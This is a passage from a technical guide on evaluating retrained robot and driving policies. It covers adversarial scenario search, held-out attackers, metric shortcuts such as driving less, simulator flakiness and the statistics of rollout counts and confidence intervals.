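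Switching policies abruptly creates a failure with few near misses, which is the hardest kind to find. The tester can create an easier version by blending the two policies' actions around R, with the old policy's share rising towards the centre. If the search misses even the easier failures, the problem is probably in the score, the budget or the code. If it finds those but misses the abrupt ones, it works only when near misses lead it to the failure.

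The size of R should match the rarest failure the tester cares about. The tester should also try random search on the same planted failures with the same number of runs, as in the classifier test with a known adversarial example.

The competition has something similar in its synthetic benchmarks, five models that a program generated to test falsifiers. On one of them, random search found no violation in ten trials in 2025, while another tool found one in every trial, after about 210 simulations on average. Nobody found a violation for another benchmark, SB2, in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the tools missed one or none exists. A planted failure removes that doubt, provided the tester first runs the combined policy in R and confirms that it fails there.

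Planted failures come from the old policy, so they may be biased toward the kinds of failure the search has already found rather than those that remain after retraining. They are also harder to build when an adversary changes the disturbance at every step, because there is no fixed θ for the wrapper to use in deciding when to switch. The tester would have to choose a pattern of disturbances as the trigger, and the search might miss that pattern but still be able to find others.

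## Failures outside the searched scenarios

A classifier's robustness holds only within its threat model, such as perturbations up to a bound ε. The set Θ of allowed scenarios plays the same role for a robot policy. Even a perfect search over Θ gives no information about scenarios outside it, where retraining may have left the policy as weak as before or made it weaker. The quadruped that learned to withstand pushes from one side still fell when pushed from the other, and OpenVLA retrained against one kind of patch failed against another.

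Testers can find out how far a repair generalizes by running the policy on scenarios from generators that were not used in retraining.

### Driving policies against several attackers

Closed-loop adversarial training (CAT) is an early example from driving. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, took 500 nine-second traffic scenes recorded on real roads, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. CAT keeps the first second of a scene and gives one other car a new path for the remaining eight, so that it will probably hit the car under test. A motion predictor proposes 32 paths, and CAT compares each with the policy's last five drives in the same scene. It picks the path i with the highest value of

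pᵢ · Σⱼ qⱼ · uᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the path in ordinary traffic and qⱼ is the probability of the policy's drive j. The factor uᵢⱼ is 0 if the two cars never touch and 0.99ᵏ if they collide at time step k.

Under CAT attacks, a policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 43.3% of the test scenes. Training on attacks prepared in advance reduced this to 37.0%, and training on attacks made against the current policy reduced it to 28.2%. CAT generated new attacks against each policy for this test, but it had also generated the training attacks, so the search method was not held out from training.

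Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, added that missing test. Their generator, SAGE, fine-tunes two copies of a traffic model, one to be aggressive and one to be realistic, and mixes their weights:

w = (1 − λ) · w_realistic + λ · w_aggressive.

Raising λ makes the traffic more dangerous without any further training. The table gives the collision rates for four policies, one trained on recorded traffic and one with each of three attackers. Each policy was tested against all three attackers.

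| Trained on | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks | SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% | 44% |
| CAT attacks | 29.8% | 38.9% | 37% |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% | 33% |
| SAGE attacks | 30.7% | 33.4% | 31% |

Under each attacker, the policy that had trained on that attacker collided least. CAT training lowered the collision rate by 15.6 percentage points under CAT attacks but only 7.2 under rule-based ones, so less than half of the improvement carried over. For rule-based training, 10.6 of 16.8 points carried over. The reported uncertainties are mostly between three and five points, so the gap between the CAT and SAGE policies under CAT attacks could be noise.

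A larger comparison had different results. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, an attacker that keeps learning as the driving policy improves and is trained to lower the policy's total reward rather than only to cause crashes. The crash rates below are averages over six reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Trained on | Recorded traffic | CAT attacks | Heuristic attacks | SAGE attacks | ADV-0 attacks |
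|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 27.9% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| CAT attacks | 18.3% | 31.3% | 26.1% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 15.9% | 27.1% | 21.7% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

Averaged over six algorithms, CAT training lowered the crash rate by 5.5 points under CAT attacks and by 4.9 under heuristic ones. Heuristic training lowered it by 5.7 points under CAT attacks and by 3.1 under its own. These averages don't show the pattern reported in the accompanying text, that the older methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones, though they may hide specialisation in some of the algorithms. How much protection carries over clearly varies between experiments, so a tester has to measure it for the policy in question.

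Neither comparison goes far outside the original Θ. Every attacker redirects other cars, in the same simulator and scenes from the same collection of recordings. The attackers do differ in how physically plausible their driving is. Against a trained policy, the rule-based attacker scored 113.7 on a penalty for implausible motion, while CAT scored 3.0 and the most aggressive SAGE setting 2.5. But a policy could score well in every column of both tables and still fail with pedestrians and cyclists, which Zhang and colleagues list as missing from CAT. The SAGE and ADV-0 studies also come from the same universities, and each found its own newest method to be the best all-round choice.

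The ADV-0 study includes one test without an attacker, on recorded scenes selected because they were dangerous or unusual. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 74% after heuristic training, 83% after CAT training and 90% after training on recorded traffic alone. CAT-trained policies had crashed slightly less often than heuristically trained ones across the five columns above, but here they had more near misses. The ranking of two retraining methods can therefore depend on the scenarios and the measure.

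### Too few kinds of failure

A search can also cover Θ poorly if it keeps returning the same kind of failure. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, argue that this is typical of adversarial testing because most searches greedily seek the most severe or most likely failure. Retraining then overfits to the few kinds of failure that the search returns.

Suppose a score below 0 is a failure. One kind of failure occurs in 10% of ordinary scenarios and scores −0.1, and another occurs in 1% and scores −0.5. A search for the lowest score will return the second kind every time, and retraining on it may not fix the first kind, which is ten times as common.

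To avoid this, RADIUM extends Dawson and Fan's sampling method and draws scenarios with a probability proportional to

p₀(θ) · e^(−max(J(π, θ) − c, 0)),

where p₀(θ) is how likely the scenario is in practice and c is the failure threshold. (The algorithm itself uses a smoothed version of the maximum.) For any failure the exponent is 0, so a severe failure gets no more weight than a mild one. In the example, RADIUM would draw the common kind ten times as often as the rare one. To keep the search from settling on one kind too early, RADIUM multiplies the exponent by a factor that rises from near 0 towards 1. The first samples are therefore close to ordinary scenarios, and later ones concentrate on failures.

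RADIUM alternates between sampling failures and sampling repaired policies, so a fresh search follows every repair.

Dawson and colleagues compared RADIUM with three other methods in 12 simulated environments, using 1,000 random scenarios per test. In problems without a camera, the version of RADIUM that uses gradients left fewer failures than the other gradient methods, and the version without gradients did better than the other gradient-free method. For a small self-driving car with a camera, the repair reduced the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in simulation and from five in 20 runs to one in 20 on the physical car.

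This is stronger evidence that RADIUM works than for the explanation of why it works. RADIUM also repairs policies differently, sampling a group of them instead of improving a single one, so variety among the failures may account for only part of the gain. The tests also used random scenarios, so they don't show what an optimising search would find in the repaired policies.

The ADV-0 study varied how greedy the attacker was and left the rest of the method alone. ADV-0 chooses among candidate attacks with probabilities

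P(k) = e^(−Jₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(−Jᵢ/T),

where Jₖ is the reward the policy is expected to earn under attack k. With T near 0, the attacker always picks the worst candidate. With T = 5, it picks almost at random. Both extremes produced worse policies than T = 0.1. A lack of variety is one possible reason for the poor result near 0, but the study's own explanation is that an attacker this aggressive overwhelms the policy early in training.

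### Robust in one direction and weaker in another

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, studied agents that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Some had ordinary training. Others had one of two kinds of adversarial training, which protect against small changes to individual pixel values. Korkmaz then altered the images in ways that require no knowledge of the agent, such as changing the brightness, blurring the picture or rotating it by a degree or two, and measured

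impact = (normal score − score with altered images) / (normal score − lowest possible score).

Adversarially trained agents did worse than ordinary ones across a wide range of settings for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. On a scale where 0 means no harm and 1 means total collapse, raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units had an impact close to 1 on an adversarially trained agent and almost none on an ordinary one.

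Not all the results went in that direction. Many of the fixed settings Korkmaz tested ruined all the agents' performance about equally. When Korkmaz blurred the images in the game BankHeist, the impact was 0.98 on the ordinary agent but 0.003 on one of the adversarially trained agents. The other adversarially trained agent's performance also collapsed, so the choice of training method mattered.

Korkmaz suggests the reason is that pixel-level attacks add fine detail to an image, while a change in brightness affects broad areas, so training against one may leave the agent more sensitive to the other. Atari agents are very different from robots, and the explanation is based on comparing the images and has not been tested by changing the training. Still, a developer who has retrained a robot policy on adversarial patches can easily check whether it has become more sensitive to ordinary changes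 in lighting.

### Passing the search by doing less

A policy can also avoid the failures in Θ without learning to handle them. In the CAT study, training with rule-based attacks reduced crashes in recorded traffic from 19.9% to 15.6% of scenes. But the car also completed less of its route on average, 62.4% instead of 72.9%. Since a crash ends the run, fewer crashes should have increased route completion. The crash rate divided by the share of the route completed fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, so most of the apparent improvement came from driving less. CAT training reduced this ratio to 0.19 and left route completion almost unchanged at 72.5%.

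Speed can reveal the same shortcut. When Nie and colleagues tested policies under SAGE attacks, the one trained on rule-based attacks drove 32% slower than the one trained on recorded traffic, and the CAT-trained policy drove 22% slower. The SAGE-trained policy drove slightly faster than the one trained on recorded traffic and collided less often, so driving slower was not the only way to avoid collisions.

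More caution is sometimes the right repair. In one of RADIUM's simulated tasks, a car must overtake two others on a highway. After the repair, it drove less aggressively and avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. Whether this counts as success depends on how much the developer values overtaking, which a score based only on collisions leaves out. ADV-0's attacker, which targets the whole reward, also finds runs where the car stalls at an intersection or leaves its intended path without hitting anything, which a search for collisions would record as passes.

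Robot arms have an even simpler way to stay safe, which is not to touch anything. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested VLA models on household tasks with separate rules for safety, such as not spilling or tipping things over. A program checks the simulator's state at every step, and counts a violation only after the robot has first engaged with an object in the task. Therefore

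share of runs with a violation = (share in which the robot engages) × (violation rate among those runs).

Models with no training for these tasks looked safe in 78–83% of runs, but they broke a rule in 30–54% of the runs in which they engaged. With one of them, π₀.₅, the robot engaged in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, or 22% of all runs. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations, it engaged in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, or 18% of all runs. The robot had become much safer when it engaged, but the overall violation rate had barely changed.

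Retraining on failures could produce the opposite pattern. Suppose π engages in 84% of runs and π′ in 41%, and both break a rule in 21% of the runs in which they engage. The overall violation rate would fall from 18% to 9% with no gain in skill. A tester can detect this by reporting the engagement rate and the task success rate alongside the safety figure. The success rate alone is not enough, because Peng and colleagues found violations in 6–21% of successful runs.

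A policy with several cameras might take another shortcut and ignore the camera that the search attacks. If every scenario in Θ puts the patch in front of a fixed camera, a policy that relies only on the wrist camera will pass them all. Ignoring an input can work well against an attack. The humanoid runner, for example, nearly always won once it could no longer observe its opponent. But an arm that ignores the fixed camera may miss an obstacle that only that camera can see.

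The tester can check for this by blanking out one camera at a time in ordinary scenarios and comparing how much the success rate falls for π and π′. If blanking the fixed camera lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points for π but only two for π′, the retrained policy has probably stopped using that camera. The tester should then attack the wrist camera, which the policy now depends on, and try scenarios that need both views.

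### Failures that no policy could avoid

Some failures are unavoidable, such as when a car swerves into the side of another and leaves its driver no time to react. Training on such cases can make a policy too cautious. Because every manoeuvre ends in a large penalty, the policy cannot learn which one would have been better, and it may learn to stay away from traffic altogether.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, call a scenario solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely. In symbols, θ is solvable if

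max over all policies π of J(π, θ) ≥ c.

Nobody can try every policy, so the researchers judged whether a scenario was solvable by using a rule-based expert driver that knows in advance where every other vehicle will go. They counted a scenario as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of its route. By this test, 606 of roughly 15,000 attack paths from an existing generator were unsolvable. After they fine-tuned the generator to prefer solvable paths, the number fell to 20. The attacks remained about as dangerous, since the shortest time to a collision averaged 0.58 seconds both before and after.

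Only 4% of the original paths were unsolvable, but their share among the selected attacks could be much higher. A search that picks the path most likely to cause a crash will tend to pick paths where a crash is unavoidable.

The expert can misjudge whether a crash was avoidable. Because it follows fixed rules, a better driver might escape a scenario in which it crashes. A tester who discards every such scenario may therefore discard real weaknesses of the policy. The expert may also succeed only because it knew the future, while a policy with ordinary sensors could not have reacted to a car that came out of a blind spot. A second expert that receives only the policy's own observations would help with this second error.

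A developer who leaves unsolvable scenarios out of retraining should still keep them in the safety record. If a push would topple the robot under any controller, the remedy may be a stronger motor or a fence around the workspace.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A simulator can report failures that would never happen in reality and miss ones that would. Contact is a common source of both errors. Simulators usually store a detailed shape for displaying an object and a coarser one for calculating collisions. The coarse shape saves computation, but it might fill the hollow of a mug or the groove of a plug. A search over plug shapes could then find one that jams in simulation but would slide in easily in reality.

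In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the more dangerous error, in which a policy that fails in reality succeeds in simulation. They deliberately distorted the collision shapes of objects without changing their appearance. Policies trained and tested with the distorted shapes picked up objects in 89% of simulated attempts on average. With the correct shapes, the success rate fell by 56 percentage points, and on a physical robot it fell by an average of 62 points across three objects. Ordinary simplifications would usually do less harm, but the experiment shows that a simulated test can miss large failures when it shares an error with the simulated training. A search that varied friction, pushes or camera angles could not have found these failures, because every scenario contained the same wrong shapes.

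The size of the mismatch between the two shapes is a poor warning sign because it also varies widely among harmless objects. A tester can instead repeat a sample of the runs with a finer collision shape, made independently of the one used in training. If the success rate changes a lot, the result depends on the approximation. This check covers only contact. Dawson and colleagues mention loose cables and dropped data packets as failures their simulator does not model.

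They also suggest that the random noise in RADIUM's search helps it avoid failures caused by quirks of the simulator, which often occupy very narrow regions. This is plausible, but the same noise would also make the search miss real failures in narrow regions. It is safer to reproduce a sample of the failures on hardware, as Goel and colleagues did with their printed plugs.

Rerunning simulated failures on the real robot exposes the simulator's false alarms but not the failures it misses. To find those, the tester also has to test the robot in scenarios that the policy passed in simulation, or draw scenarios without regard to the simulated result, as in the trials with the small car. Before the repair, the car failed in five of 20 physical runs, compared with 4.4% of simulated ones. If the true failure rate on hardware had been 4.4%, the probability of five or more failures in 20 runs would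 have been less than 0.2%. The simulator therefore almost certainly underestimated the original policy's failure rate, and its 0.6% estimate for the repaired policy may also be too low.

Physical trials are easiest to interpret when each one closely copies a simulated scenario. Peng and colleagues applied the same safety rules to a physical Franka arm in scenes that approximately matched the simulated ones, and found partial agreement with the simulated results. They consider simulation a useful but imperfect guide to safety problems on the real robot. With approximate matching, a disagreement can come from the simulator's physics or from a difference in layout, such as a cup two centimetres further left. To find out which, a tester can measure the real scene after each disagreement, enter the measured positions into the simulator and run the policy there again.

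## Random policies, noisy simulators and the number of rollouts needed

Even if a simulated scene matches the real one, two rollouts of the same policy can end differently. The policy may sample its actions, the starting state may vary, and some simulators give different results for the same scenario. A tester who runs each scenario only once can mistake a chance failure for a weakness in the policy and, after retraining, a chance success for a repair.

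### Three sources of chance

A diffusion policy starts from new random noise each time it plans its next actions, so it may insert a plug in one rollout and jam it in the next. Policies that choose discrete action tokens can avoid this randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is how *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) obtains its main results. Results obtained this way apply to the robot only if it also always takes the most probable token.

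The starting state can matter more than the choice of policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two policies for folding a T-shirt from the same five starting conditions. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, but both always succeeded from three of the starts and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had by chance been tested mostly from easy starts and the other mostly from hard ones, the first would have looked far better.

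A tester can include such variation in θ or leave it random. In the plug search, θ was the shape, and each rollout drew a random starting pose. A search that also controlled the pose could have looked for the worst pose.

Two systems in Valle, Ali and Arrieta's *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) show how randomness in the controller differs from randomness in the simulator. One is a program that uses a randomised search to assign lifts to passengers and is tested in a deterministic simulator. The other is a wheeled robot whose results vary mainly because of rounding errors, the order of events and communication delays in the simulator and the software around it.

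To find the source of the variation, a tester can record the actions from one rollout and play them back in the same scenario. If the result changes, the variation comes from the simulator. If playback always gives the same result but new rollouts from the same starting state give different results, the variation comes from the policy.

### Flaky driving simulators

Software engineers call a test flaky if its result can change between runs of the same code. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 short scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of safety violations differed between runs, and 46 of those had three or more different outcomes. The 96 include scenarios where the car broke a rule in every run but the number of violations varied, so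 the share that switched between pass and fail may be lower.

Small differences between runs appeared in all 220 scenarios, nearly always within the first few time steps. They grew so quickly that a measure of similarity fell from 100% to below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. In one scenario, a second car sometimes pulled ahead of the car under test and cut in, causing a severe collision. In other runs it stayed behind, and the collision was mild enough for the car under test to carry on.

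In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, results differed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different policies and scenarios, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the simulators. Testers have to measure flakiness in their own setup, and Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each before the main experiment.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) counted switches between pass and fail separately from changes in the score. The study tested five combinations of simulator and driving software, again with ten runs per scenario. For the most affected requirement in each combination, the share of scenarios that passed in some runs and failed in others was 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74%. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios and found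 only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared. The other 39 could indicate real failures, so flakiness alone is not a good reason to discard a scenario.

In the combination with the highest rate, the car left its lane in 240 of 1,000 random scenarios when each was run once. When each was run ten times, the car left its lane at least once in 669 scenarios, which suggests that those 669 failed in about a third of their runs on average. Because ten runs per scenario take ten times as many simulations, running new scenarios once each finds more failing scenarios for the same number of simulations. Reruns are needed only to measure how often a given scenario fails.

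### Failure as a probability

When results vary, a scenario has a failure probability,

q(π, θ) = Pr[ J(π, θ) < c ],

which covers everything the scenario leaves to chance. The tester sets a tolerance, such as 5%, and counts the scenario as a failure if q is higher. An average score is not a good substitute. If failure means a score below zero, and a policy scores 1 in nine rollouts out of ten and −1 in the tenth, its average is 0.8 but it fails 10% of the time.

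One failed rollout shows only that q, the scenario's probability of failure, is above zero. Suppose that 1% of scenarios fail 80% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time. If a search runs each scenario once, only 29% of the failures it records come from that 1%. If one of the recorded scenarios fails again in an independent rerun, the probability that it belongs to the 1% rises to 94%.

The rerun needs a new seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. With the old seed, a deterministic simulator repeats the same rollout and adds no information. The old seed doesn't help after retraining either, because π′ has different weights and may act differently from the first step. Suppose a search collects 100 scenarios that each failed in their only rollout, although each has a true failure probability of 10%. A retrained policy that is no better will pass about 90 of them,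 so the replay test will show success rising from 0% to about 90%.

Rare failures take many rollouts to confirm, but simplifying the scenario can help. Valle and colleagues removed the parts of failing scenarios that the failure didn't depend on, and the shorter versions often reproduced the failure more reliably.

Noise also affects the search itself, which should average each scenario's score over several rollouts, much as expectation over transformation averages gradients.

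### How selection inflates the gain from retraining

Suppose a search tries 200 scenarios, and the policy's true success rate is 50% in every one of them. Each scenario gets ten rollouts. The probability that a given scenario shows at most one success is

(1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.07%,

and the probability that at least one of the 200 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0107)²⁰⁰ ≈ 88%.

The worst scenario most often shows exactly one success, or 10%. If the tester reruns it without retraining the policy, the success rate will return to about 50%, an apparent gain of 40 percentage points. This is regression to the mean. It happens because the search selected the scenario partly for bad luck that does not carry over to new rollouts.

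A confidence interval computed from the original ten rollouts does not reveal the problem, because the interval is meant for a scenario that the tester chose before seeing the results. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals for ten trials, using a common approximation called the Wilson interval. For one success in ten, the interval runs from 2% to 40%, which misses the true success rate of 50%.

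Retraining on a larger set of failures doesn't remove the effect. In the same example, about 11 of the 200 scenarios will have two or fewer successes. Their average success rate will be about 18%, so a retest of those 11 will show an average gain of about 32 points.

Real scenarios differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a scenario with one success in ten would have an expected true rate of 17%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) assumes this even spread when it estimates success rates. The tester doesn't know the actual spread beforehand, and the assumption would be badly wrong in the example with 200 equal scenarios.

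The remedy is to run both π and π′ on the selected scenarios with fresh seeds and compare only those results:

gain = q(π, θ) − q(π′, θ), with both probabilities estimated from fresh rollouts.

The estimate excludes the rollouts used to select the scenario. In the example, both policies would succeed about half the time and the gain would be close to zero. Selection alone cannot explain the bad plug shapes that Goel and colleagues found, because those shapes also did badly in the physical trials, which were fresh samples.

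On a physical robot, the fresh runs of the two policies should also happen in the same session. Kress-Gazit and colleagues repeated part of their T-shirt test after someone reorganised the lab. From the same starting conditions, one policy's successes fell from 13 in 20 to none in eight. If they had tested an old policy before the reorganisation and a retrained one afterwards, the change could have hidden a real improvement. They recommend alternating between the policies without telling the evaluator which one is running.

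Selection can also make the retrained policy look better than it is. Suppose a developer trains ten copies that all have a true success rate of 80%, tests each in 50 rollouts and keeps the best. On average, the best copy will score about 88%. The developer should therefore test the chosen copy in new rollouts and report only those results.

### Confidence intervals and sample sizes

Suppose k out of n independent rollouts fail, and let X be the number of failures in another n rollouts. The exact binomial 95% interval for the failure probability runs from q_L to q_U. These limits are the values for which

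Pr[X ≥ k] = 2.5% if the failure probability is q_L,

Pr[X ≤ k] = 2.5% if the failure probability is q_U.

If no rollout fails, the lower limit is zero, and if all of them fail, the upper limit is one.

The small car whose policy Dawson and colleagues repaired failed in five of 20 physical runs before the repair and in one of 20 afterwards. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates, 9% to 49% before and 0.1% to 25% after, overlap widely. If the repair had made no difference, the repaired policy would still have had at most one of the six failures about 9% of the time. The physical runs therefore suggest an improvement but do not establish it.

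With no failures at all, the upper limit has a simple form. If the failure probability is q, the probability that n rollouts all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: after n rollouts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

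| Rollouts | Exact 95% interval if half of them fail | 95% upper limit if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19–81% | 26% |
| 20 | 27–73% | 14% |
| 50 | 36–64% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 44–56% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 0.3% |

The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. *Physical AI* (2026) instead uses a two-sided interval, which for 20 successes in 20 trials gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate, compared with 86% from the one-sided calculation. Testers should state which kind of limit they report.

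Many robot experiments are too small to support the differences they report. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without uncertainty intervals. Abuelsamen points out in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) that with 20 trials each, two success rates 20 percentage points apart are not statistically distinguishable.

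Recent guidance recommends more rollouts. Abuelsamen proposes about 100 real rollouts to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points, and *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 simulated rollouts for any claim about a single task. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute planned 50 real and 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). In *DuoBench* (2026), Jülg, Bien and colleagues ran 300 simulated rollouts per task and policy, enough to place a success rate of 26.7% between 22% and 32%.

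Comparing two policies takes more rollouts than estimating one rate. *Physical AI* calculates that a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

Running both policies from the same fresh starting states can reduce the number of rollouts needed, because only pairs with different results count towards the comparison. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 points if the results differ in 30% of pairs. About 17 pairs would then differ, with π′ alone succeeding in 14 and π alone in three. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The 30% is an assumption, and matching helps less in a simulator like CARLA, where runs of the same scenario diverge within seconds.

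Stopping a test as soon as π′ is clearly ahead produces false gains, because every look at the data is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for an improvement. Sequential tests account for these repeated looks, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends them from pass-or-fail results to graded scores. Graded scores can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score.

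All these numbers hold only if the rollouts are independent. If a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, a cup dropped in one job may spoil the next, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) advises treating the whole run as one observation. The same caution applies to repeated rollouts in a few scenarios. For claims about unfamiliar objects, Abuelsamen counts objects instead of rollouts and proposes testing 93 for a margin of ten points.

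The intervals also describe only one trained policy, not the retraining method. The two TRADES runs showed that training with another random seed can produce a very different network. A developer who wants to claim that the method works has to repeat the retraining as well.

### Why these limits do not cover the worst case

For a claim about more than one scenario, the tester has to draw scenarios at random from a stated distribution D. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over such a distribution. The corresponding failure probability is

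q_D = E[ q(π, θ) ], with θ drawn from D,

whereas a search looks for

max q(π, θ) over all θ in Θ.

After 300 random scenarios without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that q_D is below 1%. But if the policy always fails in a region that makes up 0.1% of D, the worst-case failure probability is 100%, and 300 random draws will still miss that region 74% of the time. More draws without a failure lower the limit on q_D, but no finite number limits the worst case, because the region could always be smaller. The limit on q_D also applies only while the robot's scenarios come from D.

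Rollouts from an optimising search cannot replace random draws, because the search chooses each scenario based on earlier scores. If a search makes 12,800 rollouts without a failure, the tester cannot conclude that q_D is below 3/12,800.

A confirmed failure does give a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. Suppose a search returns a scenario, and the policy fails there in 40 of 50 fresh rollouts. The exact interval for the failure probability in that scenario is 66% to 90%. The worst scenario in Θ is at least as bad as this one, so the tester can be confident that the worst-case failure probability is at least 66%.

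The tester can also treat a whole search as one trial and repeat it with independent seeds. If 20 searches find nothing, the probability that a search finds a failure, h, is below 14% with 95% confidence. The tester still needs planted failures to estimate the search's detection rate, d, and that estimate is uncertain too. If the search finds 19 of 20 independently planted failures, the exact interval for d runs from 75% to 99.9%.

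## A test procedure for a retrained policy

Most of the classifier checks also apply to robots, but testers need to run them in a fixed order. This is because most checks require rollouts, and a tester who looks at some results too early can no longer use them as an independent test. The table lists nine checks in that order. "Redefined" marks a check that needs a different form for robots, and "new" marks one that the classifier checklists lack.

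| Check | Purpose for classifiers | Form for robots | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scenarios and the failure rule (redefined) | Make the claim refutable | A range for every parameter in Θ instead of a pixel bound, and a fixed threshold c | Someone changed a range or the threshold after seeing results |
| 2. Measure ordinary performance | Show what the defence costs in accuracy | Success, engagement and speed of π and π′ in ordinary scenarios | π′ succeeds or engages less often than π |
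| 3. Replay old failures (redefined) | Try adversarial images made for an undefended network | Both policies on π's failures, with fresh seeds | π now passes many of them, or π′ passes only those it trained on |
| 4. Rerun the original search | Adapt the attack to the finished defence | A search against π′ that reuses nothing from the old one | New failures, or scores that hardly vary |
| 5. Run a held-out search | Avoid testing only with the training attack | A different method, different settings or another scenario family | More failures than the rerun found |
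| 6. Plant a known failure | Confirm that the attack works on a broken model | π acts in a small region and π′ everywhere else | The search misses the region, or random search finds it as often |
| 7. Widen the limits (redefined) | Confirm that accuracy falls to guessing | Wider parameter ranges until π′ breaks | π′ never breaks |
| 8. Plot failures against budget | Show that the attack has converged | Failures found for each number of rollouts | The curve is still rising at the end |
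| 9. Confirm on hardware (new) | None | A sample of simulated failures and passes on the real robot | Scenarios that π′ passed in simulation fail |

Some classifier checks do not apply when the search does not use gradients, because there is no single-step attack to compare with an iterative one and no white-box attack that should beat a black-box one.

### Rules, ordinary performance and old failures

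Athalye and colleagues ask for claims that someone else can test, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. Since no single ε can bound robot scenarios, the tester has to give a range for each parameter, preferably based on measurements of the robot's workplace. Carlini and colleagues consider pixel bounds a poor match for real threats even for images. They expect a classifier that fails within such bounds to fail under realistic conditions too, but passing the test does not show that it is safe under those conditions.

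The tester should define failure just as carefully. Peng and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 scenarios, stored the starting state of each and judged every simulated rollout by rules set beforehand. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed hazards such as knives in the way of VLA models, and required every scene to be physically valid and the original task to still be possible. The tester should also decide beforehand when two similar counterexamples count as one failure.

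Their results show why the procedure measures ordinary performance early. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of the hazardous runs. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. Retraining that damages a policy's skill can therefore make the policy look safer.

Retraining need not hurt ordinary performance much. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) retrained the VLA model π₀.₅ on bad scenarios found by a search. The model's ordinary failure rate rose only from 4.0% to 5.0%, while its failure rate with badly rotated objects fell from 85.8% to 56.8%. The 56.8% describes the retrained model's worst case only if the search was rerun against that model.

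Replaying π's old failures on π′ resembles a transfer attack from an undefended network, but it is a weaker test because π′ has usually trained on those scenarios. A developer can make the replay more informative by keeping a random fifth of π's failures out of retraining. If π′ passes 90% of the failures it trained on but only 40% of the held-out ones, it has mostly learned individual scenarios.

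### Two fresh searches

The tester should first rerun the original search, with its old settings, on both π and π′. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a model with its defence removed, and here that model is π. If the search no longer finds failures in π, something other than retraining has changed the result, perhaps a simulator update.

Using the old settings makes the two results comparable, but those settings may work poorly against π′. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of six defended policies against 432 settings of one learned attack. The settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another. The tester should therefore tune the search again for π′, then run the best setting with fresh seeds to look for the worst failures.

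A search that produces new scenarios is not automatically held out. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) tests simulated legged robots on newly generated perturbations, independent of those from training. This is better than a replay, but if the same algorithm generated both sets, it is the fourth check in the table rather than the fifth.

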